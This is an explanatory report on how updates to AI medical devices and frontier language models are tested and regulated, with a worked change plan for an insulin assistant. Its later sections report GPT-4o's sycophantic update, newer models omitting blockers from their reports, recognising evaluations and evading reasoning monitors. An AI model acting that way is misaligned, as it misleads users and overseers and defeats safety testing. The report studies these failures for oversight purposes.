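The intensive care example is the most relevant to language models. The manufacturer retrained its model to improve sensitivity and noticed that it had also gained an unplanned ability to predict trouble. A monitor's manufacturer can leave such an ability out of its claims, and the alarm will work as before. But patients may discover a freely generating assistant's new ability just by asking. If a new model is good at interpreting photographs of wounds and the app accepts photographs, some patients will send them regardless of the label.

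### An update made under a plan

One published example of such an update involves Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its maker, IMVARIA, then added a second model with a different architecture. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the software falls back on the original model.

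The researchers tested both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, whose data had not been used in training. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the original, and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, and it clearly met that requirement.

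Ten points is a generous margin for a program with a sensitivity of 41%. In a large enough test, a version with a sensitivity of 32% could have passed, even though it would find about a fifth fewer patients than the original. So if FDA has accepted a loose pass mark, a manufacturer can follow its plan and still release a worse product.

IMVARIA's case is a useful precedent because it shows that a plan can cover a substantial change to a model. But IMVARIA trained the new model itself, and the software only had to answer yes or no for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, usually with tissue samples. A developer that replaces a language model supplied by another company has neither advantage.

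### What UpDoc may change

UpDoc's plan is closer to the diabetes assistant. In its decision summary, FDA says there are six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary also lists five.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | The target range for fasting blood sugar, the maximum dose a clinician can enter, and the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar |
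| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins and updated dosing ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, and sliding scales, which set the dose according to the current reading |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, and new layouts or colours |
| Data input | Readings from a new glucose sensor or from Apple's health app, and additional voice commands |

Some of these changes are bigger than they sound. In the summary attached to FDA's clearance letter, the company describes the new dosing features as an expansion of options "within the cleared dosing logic". But carbohydrate counting calculates a dose from what the patient is about to eat, and the company's comparison table lists it as a feature of the older d-Nav device but not of UpDoc. Redefining the symptoms of low blood sugar could also alter when the software locks. Whether such changes stay within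 the plan depends on detailed specifications that the public summaries omit.

FDA reports that every change must pass all the automated tests, that imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and that no unit conversion may be wrong. Dosing must also remain deterministic. Experts review each change, and the company tests it with users where the risk justifies it.

Requiring every test to pass suits ordinary code, which either converts a unit correctly or does not, but it is less informative about speech. If a new voice feature records the right number in all 500 test recordings, its error rate could still be 0.6%. FDA classes additional languages as an interface change. Checking translated instructions is fairly simple, but if patients can also speak to the assistant in Spanish, the company needs to retest how well it recognizes spoken numbers.

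Neither document lists a new language model or a prompt edit among the permitted changes. That does not prohibit them, but the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether such a change could significantly affect safety, and FDA might disagree. Innolitics reports that FDA publicly rejected a decision by the device maker Nihon Kohden to document a change internally instead of submitting it.

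### Canada, the UK and the EU

FDA developed its approach alongside Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. *From Bench to Bedside* recounts that the three regulators issued joint principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. In October 2023 they issued five principles for change control plans. Under these five, a plan should be focused and bounded, reflect the device's risks, be based on evidence, be transparent, and take the product's whole life into account. The principles are compatible with FDA's guidance but much less detailed, and they don't specify how to test a new version.

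The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. There is a reasonable argument that planned manual updates are exempt too, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification refers to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. The Act doesn't prescribe anything like FDA's four-part protocol, and the EU's separate rules on medical devices still apply.

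The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028.

### A sample plan for the diabetes assistant

Suppose the diabetes assistant uses a rented language model to classify messages, extract blood sugar readings and choose among 1,200 approved answers. Ordinary code sets the dose. Its developer might propose these three changes:

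| Change | Limits | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| New library answers | At most 50 per quarter, on topics that the assistant already covers, and none that states a dose | Two clinicians approve each answer. No dangerous selections in 3,000 new messages, 60 for each answer. All 300 test emergencies recognised. |
| Prompt edit | Only the wording of the instructions for choosing answers, with no new categories, tools or thresholds | At most 95 selection errors in 9,500 answered messages. All 300 emergencies recognised. Fallback use no more than two percentage points above the original version's. |
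| New foundation model | A dated version that returns the same fields as the old one, with none of its own text reaching patients and no change to the dosing code | Everything required for a prompt edit. No harmful answers in 30,000 conversations. No wrong readings in 3,000 messages that contain one. |

New answers need testing because the model may select them when an old answer is the right one. Suppose clinicians add an answer about fasting after a double dose. Even if that answer is correct, the model may start selecting it for patients who ask about ordinary fasting. The 60 messages for each answer should therefore include questions that are close to its topic but need a different reply.

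Prompt edits need a full test even if they look trivial, as Anthropic's limits on reply length showed. The pass mark for how often the system uses its fallback keeps an edit from passing just because it makes the model answer less often.

The response library greatly reduces the review needed for a new foundation model. If clinicians have already graded 30,000 test conversations and the new model chooses a different answer in 5% of them, they need to review only those 1,500. At ten minutes each, that takes 250 hours instead of 5,000. The saving is smaller in long conversations, because a patient might have responded differently to the new answer. Even if the model makes no errors on 3,000 readings, its true error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so the assistant should also ask patients to confirm each reading.

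The rest of the protocol could be short. Someone outside the development team would hold the test messages and replace them after a set number of uses. The developer would compare each new version with the previous one and the original, release it to 5% of patients first, and keep the old version ready. The app would tell patients what had changed.

The main concern in the impact assessment is that the changes affect one another. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with its successor, and the developer tested the quarterly answers with the old model. After changing the model, the developer would have to retest the whole library and the current prompt. It should also make only one change at a time, so that it can tell which one caused a failure.

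FDA would probably find the library answers easiest to accept, because they resemble UpDoc's updates for new insulins. It could plausibly accept the prompt edit too, given such narrow limits. The foundation model change is doubtful, because the next model may not exist when the developer writes the plan, and the developer will never control its training data. FDA might authorise the device only if the developer removed that change from the plan or withdrew the plan entirely.

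The best argument for including model replacement in the plan is that the new model could not write anything to patients. A developer that also used the model to compose explanations freely could not offer this assurance, and should leave free composition out of the plan. A response library may therefore make later changes easier to authorise, a benefit that a comparison of harm rates misses. This matters when a supplier retires a model at short notice.

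### How many devices have plans

Most manufacturers do not have a predetermined change control plan. The table combines a published study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, with later counts by Innolitics.

| Period | AI-enabled devices authorised | Devices with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 28 (17%) |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 (10%) |
| April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 (14%) |

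The counts may not be strictly comparable. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) reports 331 authorisations for 2025, not 295. The table is therefore weak evidence of a trend, but the share is low in every period.

A research letter in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, calls this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. That may be true, but some manufacturers may have no significant changes in mind. Others may not know before the first sale what they will want to change, so a plan is of little use to them. The figures also count only plans, not the updates made under them, so they don't show how often manufacturers use the plans they have.

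### Whether the devices help patients

Evidence that AI devices improve patients' health is much scarcer than predetermined change control plans are. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined the devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked only 34 of them to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Just three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

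The researchers found trials through links in FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some. They also point out that a lack of published evidence does not mean FDA's oversight is deficient, since FDA has monitoring information it doesn't publish. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the devices.

Fibresolve's test showed that the new version was about as accurate as the old one, but it could not show that either version helps patients live longer or avoid unnecessary biopsies. If the original device does not help patients, an update can meet every pass mark in its change control plan and still not help them.

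The framework therefore offers other fields a convincing procedure, but less convincing evidence that the procedure protects people. The manufacturer has to commit to its tests before it knows the results, a failed test blocks the release, and breaking the plan has legal consequences. All of this could work outside medicine. But more than half of the 2024 plans were for radiology devices, which typically perform a narrow task that experts can check. There is much less experience with conversational products, and a regulator that borrowed the framework for them would still need separate evidence that the first version was safe.

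## Replacing the model and monitoring the result

The sample plan for the diabetes assistant lets the developer move to a new foundation model that passes a list of tests. A supplier that retires the old model can force such a move at 60 days' notice, so the team needs a procedure that it can start quickly:

1. Freeze the test cases, the pass marks and the old version.
2. Run both versions on the same cases.
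3. Have clinicians read every new failure, meaning a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.
4. Run the new version on real messages while patients see only the old version's replies.
5. Release the new version to a small share of patients.
6. Widen the release in stages, or return everyone to the old version.

If the new model needs a different prompt, the developer should write it before the comparison begins, using cases outside the comparison. Replies can vary by chance, so the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many cases go from right to wrong without any change, and repeat each new failure several times on both versions.

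The hidden run in step 4 shows how the new model handles messages that the testers did not think of. In two weeks the assistant receives about 25,000 messages, including about 125 emergencies. If the two versions give different answers to 5% of all messages, clinicians have 1,250 disagreements to read, which takes about 210 hours. Reading the disagreements won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

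A small release mostly reveals obvious faults, such as long waits or a jump in use of the fallback. If 5% of patients use the new version for a month, they hold about 2,500 conversations. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, there is only a 22% chance that at least one of those conversations is harmful. The developer should assign patients rather than messages to a version, so that nobody switches models halfway through a conversation.

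The team should decide in advance what will make it switch back to the old model, such as one confirmed missed emergency. Switching back is possible only while the supplier still offers the old model. It can also fail if the new version has stored patient notes in a form that the old one misreads, so the team should test switching back as well.

### Comparing the versions case by case

Suppose the old version is right on 96% of 2,000 test cases and the new one on 97%. The new version fixes 50 old errors and adds 30 new failures:

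| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,890 | 30 | 1,920 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |

The 1,920 cases on which both versions are right or both are wrong cannot show which is better. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the 80 cases that changed. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. With *b* fixes and *c* new failures, the test statistic is

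(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and values of 5.0 or more about 2.5% of the time, so the new version is probably more accurate on cases like these. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

Pairing the cases makes the test more sensitive. If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 cases and got the same two percentages, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8.5% of the time.

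### Three missed emergencies

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 cases are emergencies, the old version recognised them all, and three of the 30 new failures are emergencies the new version missed. The overall score is still 97%, and McNemar's result does not change, because the test counts a missed emergency and a clumsy answer about diet as one failure each.

Running the test on the emergencies alone doesn't help, because only three cases changed, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The test would need at least six changed cases, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% level. A team that waits for statistical significance would have to accept five missed emergencies.

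The assistant handles about 250 real emergencies a month, so missing 3% of them means seven or eight missed emergencies. On the other 1,900 cases, the new version fixes 50 errors and introduces 27, a net gain of 1.2%, or about 600 fewer ordinary errors a month. The update therefore does patients more harm than good if missing an emergency is more than about 80 times as bad as an ordinary error, which it surely is when the patient may lose consciousness.

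Three cases are a small sample, and the true miss rate could be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. But the old version is still available, so the developer loses little by refusing the update until the failures are understood. The developer could then change the prompt and test again with new emergencies, since a prompt that fixes the three known cases may not fix others.

The developer could also keep the old model for the emergency check and use the new one for everything else. Or it could run both and raise an alarm if either detects an emergency. This would catch all 100 test cases, but false alarms could rise from 2% of harmless messages to as much as 4%, and the arrangement ends when the supplier retires the old model.

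### How much worse is acceptable

A new version need not be better to be worth having. It may be cheaper, or the old one may be about to disappear. The developer then wants to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new version is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. It passes if

lower end of the confidence interval for (new accuracy − old accuracy) > −margin

With a margin of one percentage point, the new version passes easily on the full set of 2,000 cases, because the lower end of the interval is 0.1. It fails on the 100 emergencies, because even the best estimate is three points worse.

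By the rule of three, the developer needs 300 emergencies without a new failure to meet a margin of one percentage point, or about 470 if the developer allows one new failure.

The developer should translate the margin from a percentage into patients. With 250 emergencies a month, a one-point margin allows up to 30 more missed emergencies a year. Clinicians and patients should decide whether the new version's benefits justify that risk, and the regulator should approve their choice before anyone sees the results. A statistician can calculate how many cases a margin requires but cannot say whether it is acceptable. The developer should not set the margin alone, because a wide one requires less testing and makes approval more likely. Margins can be loose, as with IMVARIA's ten-point margin for its lung software.

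### Research on new failures

Engineers also call new failures regressions or negative flips. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together. The person has learned when to trust the old version, but the new version goes wrong in different cases. For example, a patient who found the assistant reliable about low readings may have stopped checking them herself.

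A new model often fails on cases the old one got right, even when its overall accuracy is higher. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) found such failures across the tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language tests. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) also found them in larger models, even when a model and its successor were given the same extra training for a particular task.

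Training the new model to imitate the old one can reduce new failures, but imitating it in every case would also preserve its mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with more weight on the cases that the old model got right. They reduced new failures further by having the new model imitate a group of models instead of a single one. *MUSCLE* adds a small trained component, called a compatibility adapter, which cut new failures by up to 40% in updates such as the one from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. A 40% cut would remove 12 of the diabetes assistant's 30 new failures, but might not remove any of the three missed emergencies.

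These models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over. The methods also require access to the model's weights, which developers who rent a model usually lack, though they can still adjust the prompt. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023), a case study on detecting abusive comments, found that a supplier's update could lower accuracy and change which prompt worked best. Developers should therefore try several prompts with the new model and choose the one with the fewest serious new failures.

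### What each kind of monitoring misses

Step 6 gives every patient the new version, and the developer has to monitor it from then on. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists three ways to monitor it.

Re-benchmarking means running the pre-release tests again. The manufacturer would do this on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, according to Wilson Sonsini, and Hall Render says the original results would serve as the baseline. This works well for detecting changes in the software, but it can't detect changes in the patients. If the developer wrote the test cases in autumn, the assistant will get the same score during Ramadan, when its real error rate is four times as high. FDA similarly noted in an earlier request for comments, summarised on Mondaq, that static benchmarks are not designed to predict real-world behaviour.

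Independent clinicians could instead review samples of real conversations. They would see new kinds of question but would seldom see a rare harm. If they read a random 1% of conversations, each harmful one has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the first one they read would be, on average, the 100th to occur. If they read a share *f*, the average is 1/*f*, whatever the harm rate. At 50,000 conversations a month, a 1% sample takes 83 hours to read each month. With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, they would read the first harmful conversation after about 20 months on average.

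Reviewers can do much better by reading every conversation that involves low readings, complaints or unusual symptoms, plus a smaller random sample in case the selection misses something. Even then, a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards to the patient, who may have followed bad advice and never written again.

The third option is to look for drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in the messages, the surrounding data or the model's behaviour. Software can do this continuously and cheaply, and would easily detect a rise in the share of fasting questions from 1% to 15%. But drift detection cannot find a fault that was there from the start, and it can miss a dangerous change in a small group. If the assistant usually flags 250 emergencies a month and a new model misses ten of them, the count falls to 240, which is within the normal variation of about 16 either way.

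Innolitics reports that FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. Such software could check every conversation, which would remove the sampling problem. But if the supervisor runs on the same supplier's model as the assistant, one update can affect both, and the supervisor may stop flagging a mistake just as the assistant starts making it. The developer should use a different, locked model for supervision and, as with any model grader, keep testing it with planted dangerous replies.

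### Less evidence before release, more after

The discussion paper's central question is whether FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics, which would gain business from such a change, makes the fullest case for this trade. A study before release tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, the firm proposed comparing a device's outputs with synthetic test data every night, to catch drift as it happens, and argued that FDA could then accept less evidence before release.

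Real conversations are indeed better evidence than invented ones, but whether patients benefit depends on when the developer reviews them. Suppose the developer tests 3,000 conversations before release instead of 30,000. This saves 4,500 hours of grading but cannot rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the saved hours are spread over a year, clinicians can read 4.5% of conversations, and on average about 22 harmful ones occur before they find the first. If clinicians instead read every conversation from a small initial release, they find the first harmful one as soon as it happens and can phone the patient.

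FDA has offered this kind of exchange before. Lenz cites guidance under which FDA may authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, provided data are collected after release, but says FDA's device centre has been reluctant to agree to this in practice. For an insulin assistant, the open questions are about safety, which makes the exchange harder to justify. Lenz adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Without the power to stop sales promptly, FDA would give up evidence before release and have only the manufacturer's promise to rely on.

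Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies filed comments by October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and to take account of safeguards and controls after release. That fits a limited version of the exchange, but companies have been less keen on monitoring, its other half. When FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in general, industry groups opposed universal requirements after release, according to MedTech Dive.

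Provider groups told FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own products, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter. The provider groups have the better argument on testing, because a small clinic can report a bad answer but cannot rerun 2,000 test cases.

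In the 2025 consultation, patients called for stronger reporting after release. This does not mean they would accept weaker evidence before release, and they bear the risk if monitoring fails. Accepting weaker evidence in return for stronger monitoring is reasonable for functions whose errors are frequent enough to detect and mild enough to reverse, such as explaining how insulin works. It is unreasonable for dosing and emergency advice, where the first error that monitoring detects may have killed a patient.

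### FDA's pilot for digital health devices

FDA is already trying a version of the exchange. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for digital health devices used in a Medicare programme that pays for results in chronic disease. FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while a selected manufacturer offers its device to patients for an agreed use and collects and reports data on how they fare.

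The pilot is open to generative products but not limited to them. Limbic's voice agent was available to Medicare patients with depression by late August 2026, according to Innolitics. Admission is not a finding that a product is safe and effective, and it does not exempt other companies from the usual rules. Because Limbic excludes some patients and uses clinical supervision, good results would be weak evidence for an unsupervised product open to everyone.

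### Changes that the supplier starts

All six steps depend on the developer knowing that a change is coming. Crowell & Moring lists a supplier's updates to a foundation model separately from deliberate modifications and gradual evolution of the model. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation is impossible if the supplier has already made the change.

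Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by the supplier. This would reveal a large change quickly, but a small test can miss a dangerous change. If a new model fails on 1.5% of the cases the old one passed, a nightly test of 200 cases would show about three new failures and probably no missed emergency. An alarm should therefore start the full comparison, and the affected functions should use the fallback until it is finished.

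Covington notes that FDA has asked about contracts as well as technical controls. Hall Render advises companies to review terms on versions, update notices, audits, incidents and contingency plans. For the diabetes assistant, useful terms might be:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Versions | The supplier keeps a dated model unchanged, including its filters and default settings |
| Notice | At least six months before retirement |
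| Overlap | Old and new models both available throughout the changeover |
| Incidents | The supplier reports known faults within 24 hours |
| Audits | The developer can inspect records of changes to the service |

Two weeks of testing, two weeks of hidden running and four weeks of gradual release take 56 days, nearly all of a 60-day notice period. An FDA review as long as UpDoc's would bring the total to 141 days, so six months' notice is not excessive.

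A small developer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, and a supplier may have to fix a security flaw before it can give notice. Compensation for a breach also can't undo a patient's injury. The developer remains responsible for the device regardless of the contract, so it needs a fallback that works without the supplier's model, such as a menu of approved answers and a nurse's phone number.

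## How updates to frontier models are reviewed now

The supplier of a foundation model also tests updates before release, but it tests them for a general-purpose product. Millions of people ask such products about their health. Because the supplier makes no medical claim, FDA does not normally review the product or its updates, and the supplier largely decides for itself whether an update is good enough and how much to publish about it.

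### Four kinds of change

Large developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests and their results, when they release a new model, but they publish less about other changes.

| Change | Example | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software or hardware | The faults that degraded Claude's replies in August 2025 | Rarely, except for an explanation after something goes wrong |
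| System prompt | Anthropic's limits on the length of Claude Code's replies | Rarely |
| Further training of the same model | OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o | Increasingly, though not for GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| New model | GPT-6.2 Astra | Usually a system card |

OpenAI now publishes more about further training than it did in 2025, when it wrote system cards for what it called "big new launches" and release notes for updates to existing models. It released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Fifteen days later it updated both under the same names and published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026). The card has sections on health, mental health, hallucinations and alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI,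 2026), for the flagship model released that month, covers much the same topics.

Whether an updated model counts as a new one is mostly a matter of naming, so a customer can't tell from a version number how much the behaviour has changed. The October update kept the old names, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents an "upgrade to GPT-6 Sol" under a new one. OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 as the latest in the GPT-5 series and described its safety approach as largely the same as for the previous two versions.

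Even a full card is of limited use to the diabetes assistant's developer, because overall scores do not show which cases the updated model newly fails. Cards also change, so anyone who relies on one should keep a dated copy. For example, OpenAI amended the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, six days after the card's date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an ordinary update occurred when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI explained the failure twice within a week, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

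OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, it trained the model further, first on examples of ideal replies and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight given to each strongly affects the result.

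Suppose a patient announces that she is halving her insulin because she feels fine. One reply warns her plainly. It scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for how much users would like it. Another praises her for listening to her body and mentions the clinic at the end, and it scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 90% of the weight, the warning wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If quality has 60%, the praise wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

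In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes in one update, including better use of feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's first account gave a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

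The updated model then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It tracked hallucination and deception but generally did not block launches over them. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI explicitly discourages it in its public rules for model behaviour and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

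Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. None of them named sycophancy, but some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

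The A/B test was weaker evidence for the update than it looked, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. The test was therefore not fully independent of the training, and the team should have given more weight to the testers' unease.

OpenAI withdrew the update within a week of its release:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
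| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Return to the previous version begins and takes about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI wrote that the new version had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health. It also admitted that it had not fully appreciated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The release went from its first users to all of them in about a day, which left no time to notice these problems while it was still small. The Sunday night repair was itself a prompt change on a live product, which is defensible in an emergency, especially when the old version is ready to be restored.

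OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes had contained too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

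These fixes are sensible, and the October 2026 card suggests that the promise about communication had some effect. But the company's promises are voluntary. A general-purpose developer that releases an update against its testers' advice has usually broken only its own policy, whereas if a medical device maker departs from its authorised change control plan, the device is generally considered legally adulterated.

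### GPT-6.2 Astra against its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after the date on GPT-6 Astra's card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

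This regression should matter to a medical developer. If the diabetes assistant's software cannot open a patient's record, the model should report that, because a confident answer that ignores her prescribed maximum dose is worse than no answer. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but a developer that uses the model directly has to write and test its own.

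One test in the card is called "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI said in 2025 that deception was among the faults that could block a launch. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway and disclosed the fault. That may have been reasonable, since the models improved elsewhere and the instructions help. But the 2025 promise did not include a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result was close to one.

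The similar scores are also hard to interpret. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. Suppose neither version misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 2% of the rest, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the new version recognises 80% and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, they also measure 1%. In real use, with no tests to recognise, the new version would misbehave two and a half times as often.

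Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the problem was already serious with GPT-6 Astra. The safety lab Apollo Research, quoted in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about that model's alignment in either direction. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but scores would also be equal if nothing had changed.

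Comparing each version only with the last one also makes it harder to notice declines that add up over several updates. OpenAI reported that misbehaviour was harder to detect in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol by reading the model's written reasoning and watching its actions. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was then better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. To catch such declines, frontier developers could also compare each update with the original version, as the FDA asks device makers to do, at least on tests that have not become too easy.

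Outside testing caught one new failure before release. SecureBio, an independent organisation, describes its assessment of biological risks in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant refused only about 2% of one set of dangerous requests, although previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so only one of the two layers of protection had failed.

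SecureBio received the updated configurations on 6 November, delivered its final report on 13 November and published a summary on 2 December, two weeks after the launch. The testers had a week to examine the likely release version. That is impressively fast, but SecureBio was checking whether the model would help users with biological weapons, so its assessment would not have covered a new failure in advice about insulin.

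### What the law requires of a changed model

Few legal duties apply specifically to updates. The main ones concern very severe risks.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment |
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Keep technical documentation up to date; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | From release onwards |
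| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A change that materially undermines the earlier case that systemic risks are acceptable | Reassess the risks and update the report to the EU's AI Office | Before release if the company made the change deliberately |
| US framework of 2026 | Release of a top model | None that binds; developers may give the government access | Up to 30 days before release |

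California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The report, which can be a system card, must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The statute does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but a developer that sets a high threshold will have fewer updates to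 report.

An update like GPT-4o's would probably add little to such a report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. A model that gives bad advice to thousands of patients in separate conversations does not fit that definition, even if the total harm is greater.

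The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's development, so the provider's duties continue through every update. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The diabetes assistant's developer would use far less than that to train a model on a few thousand conversations.

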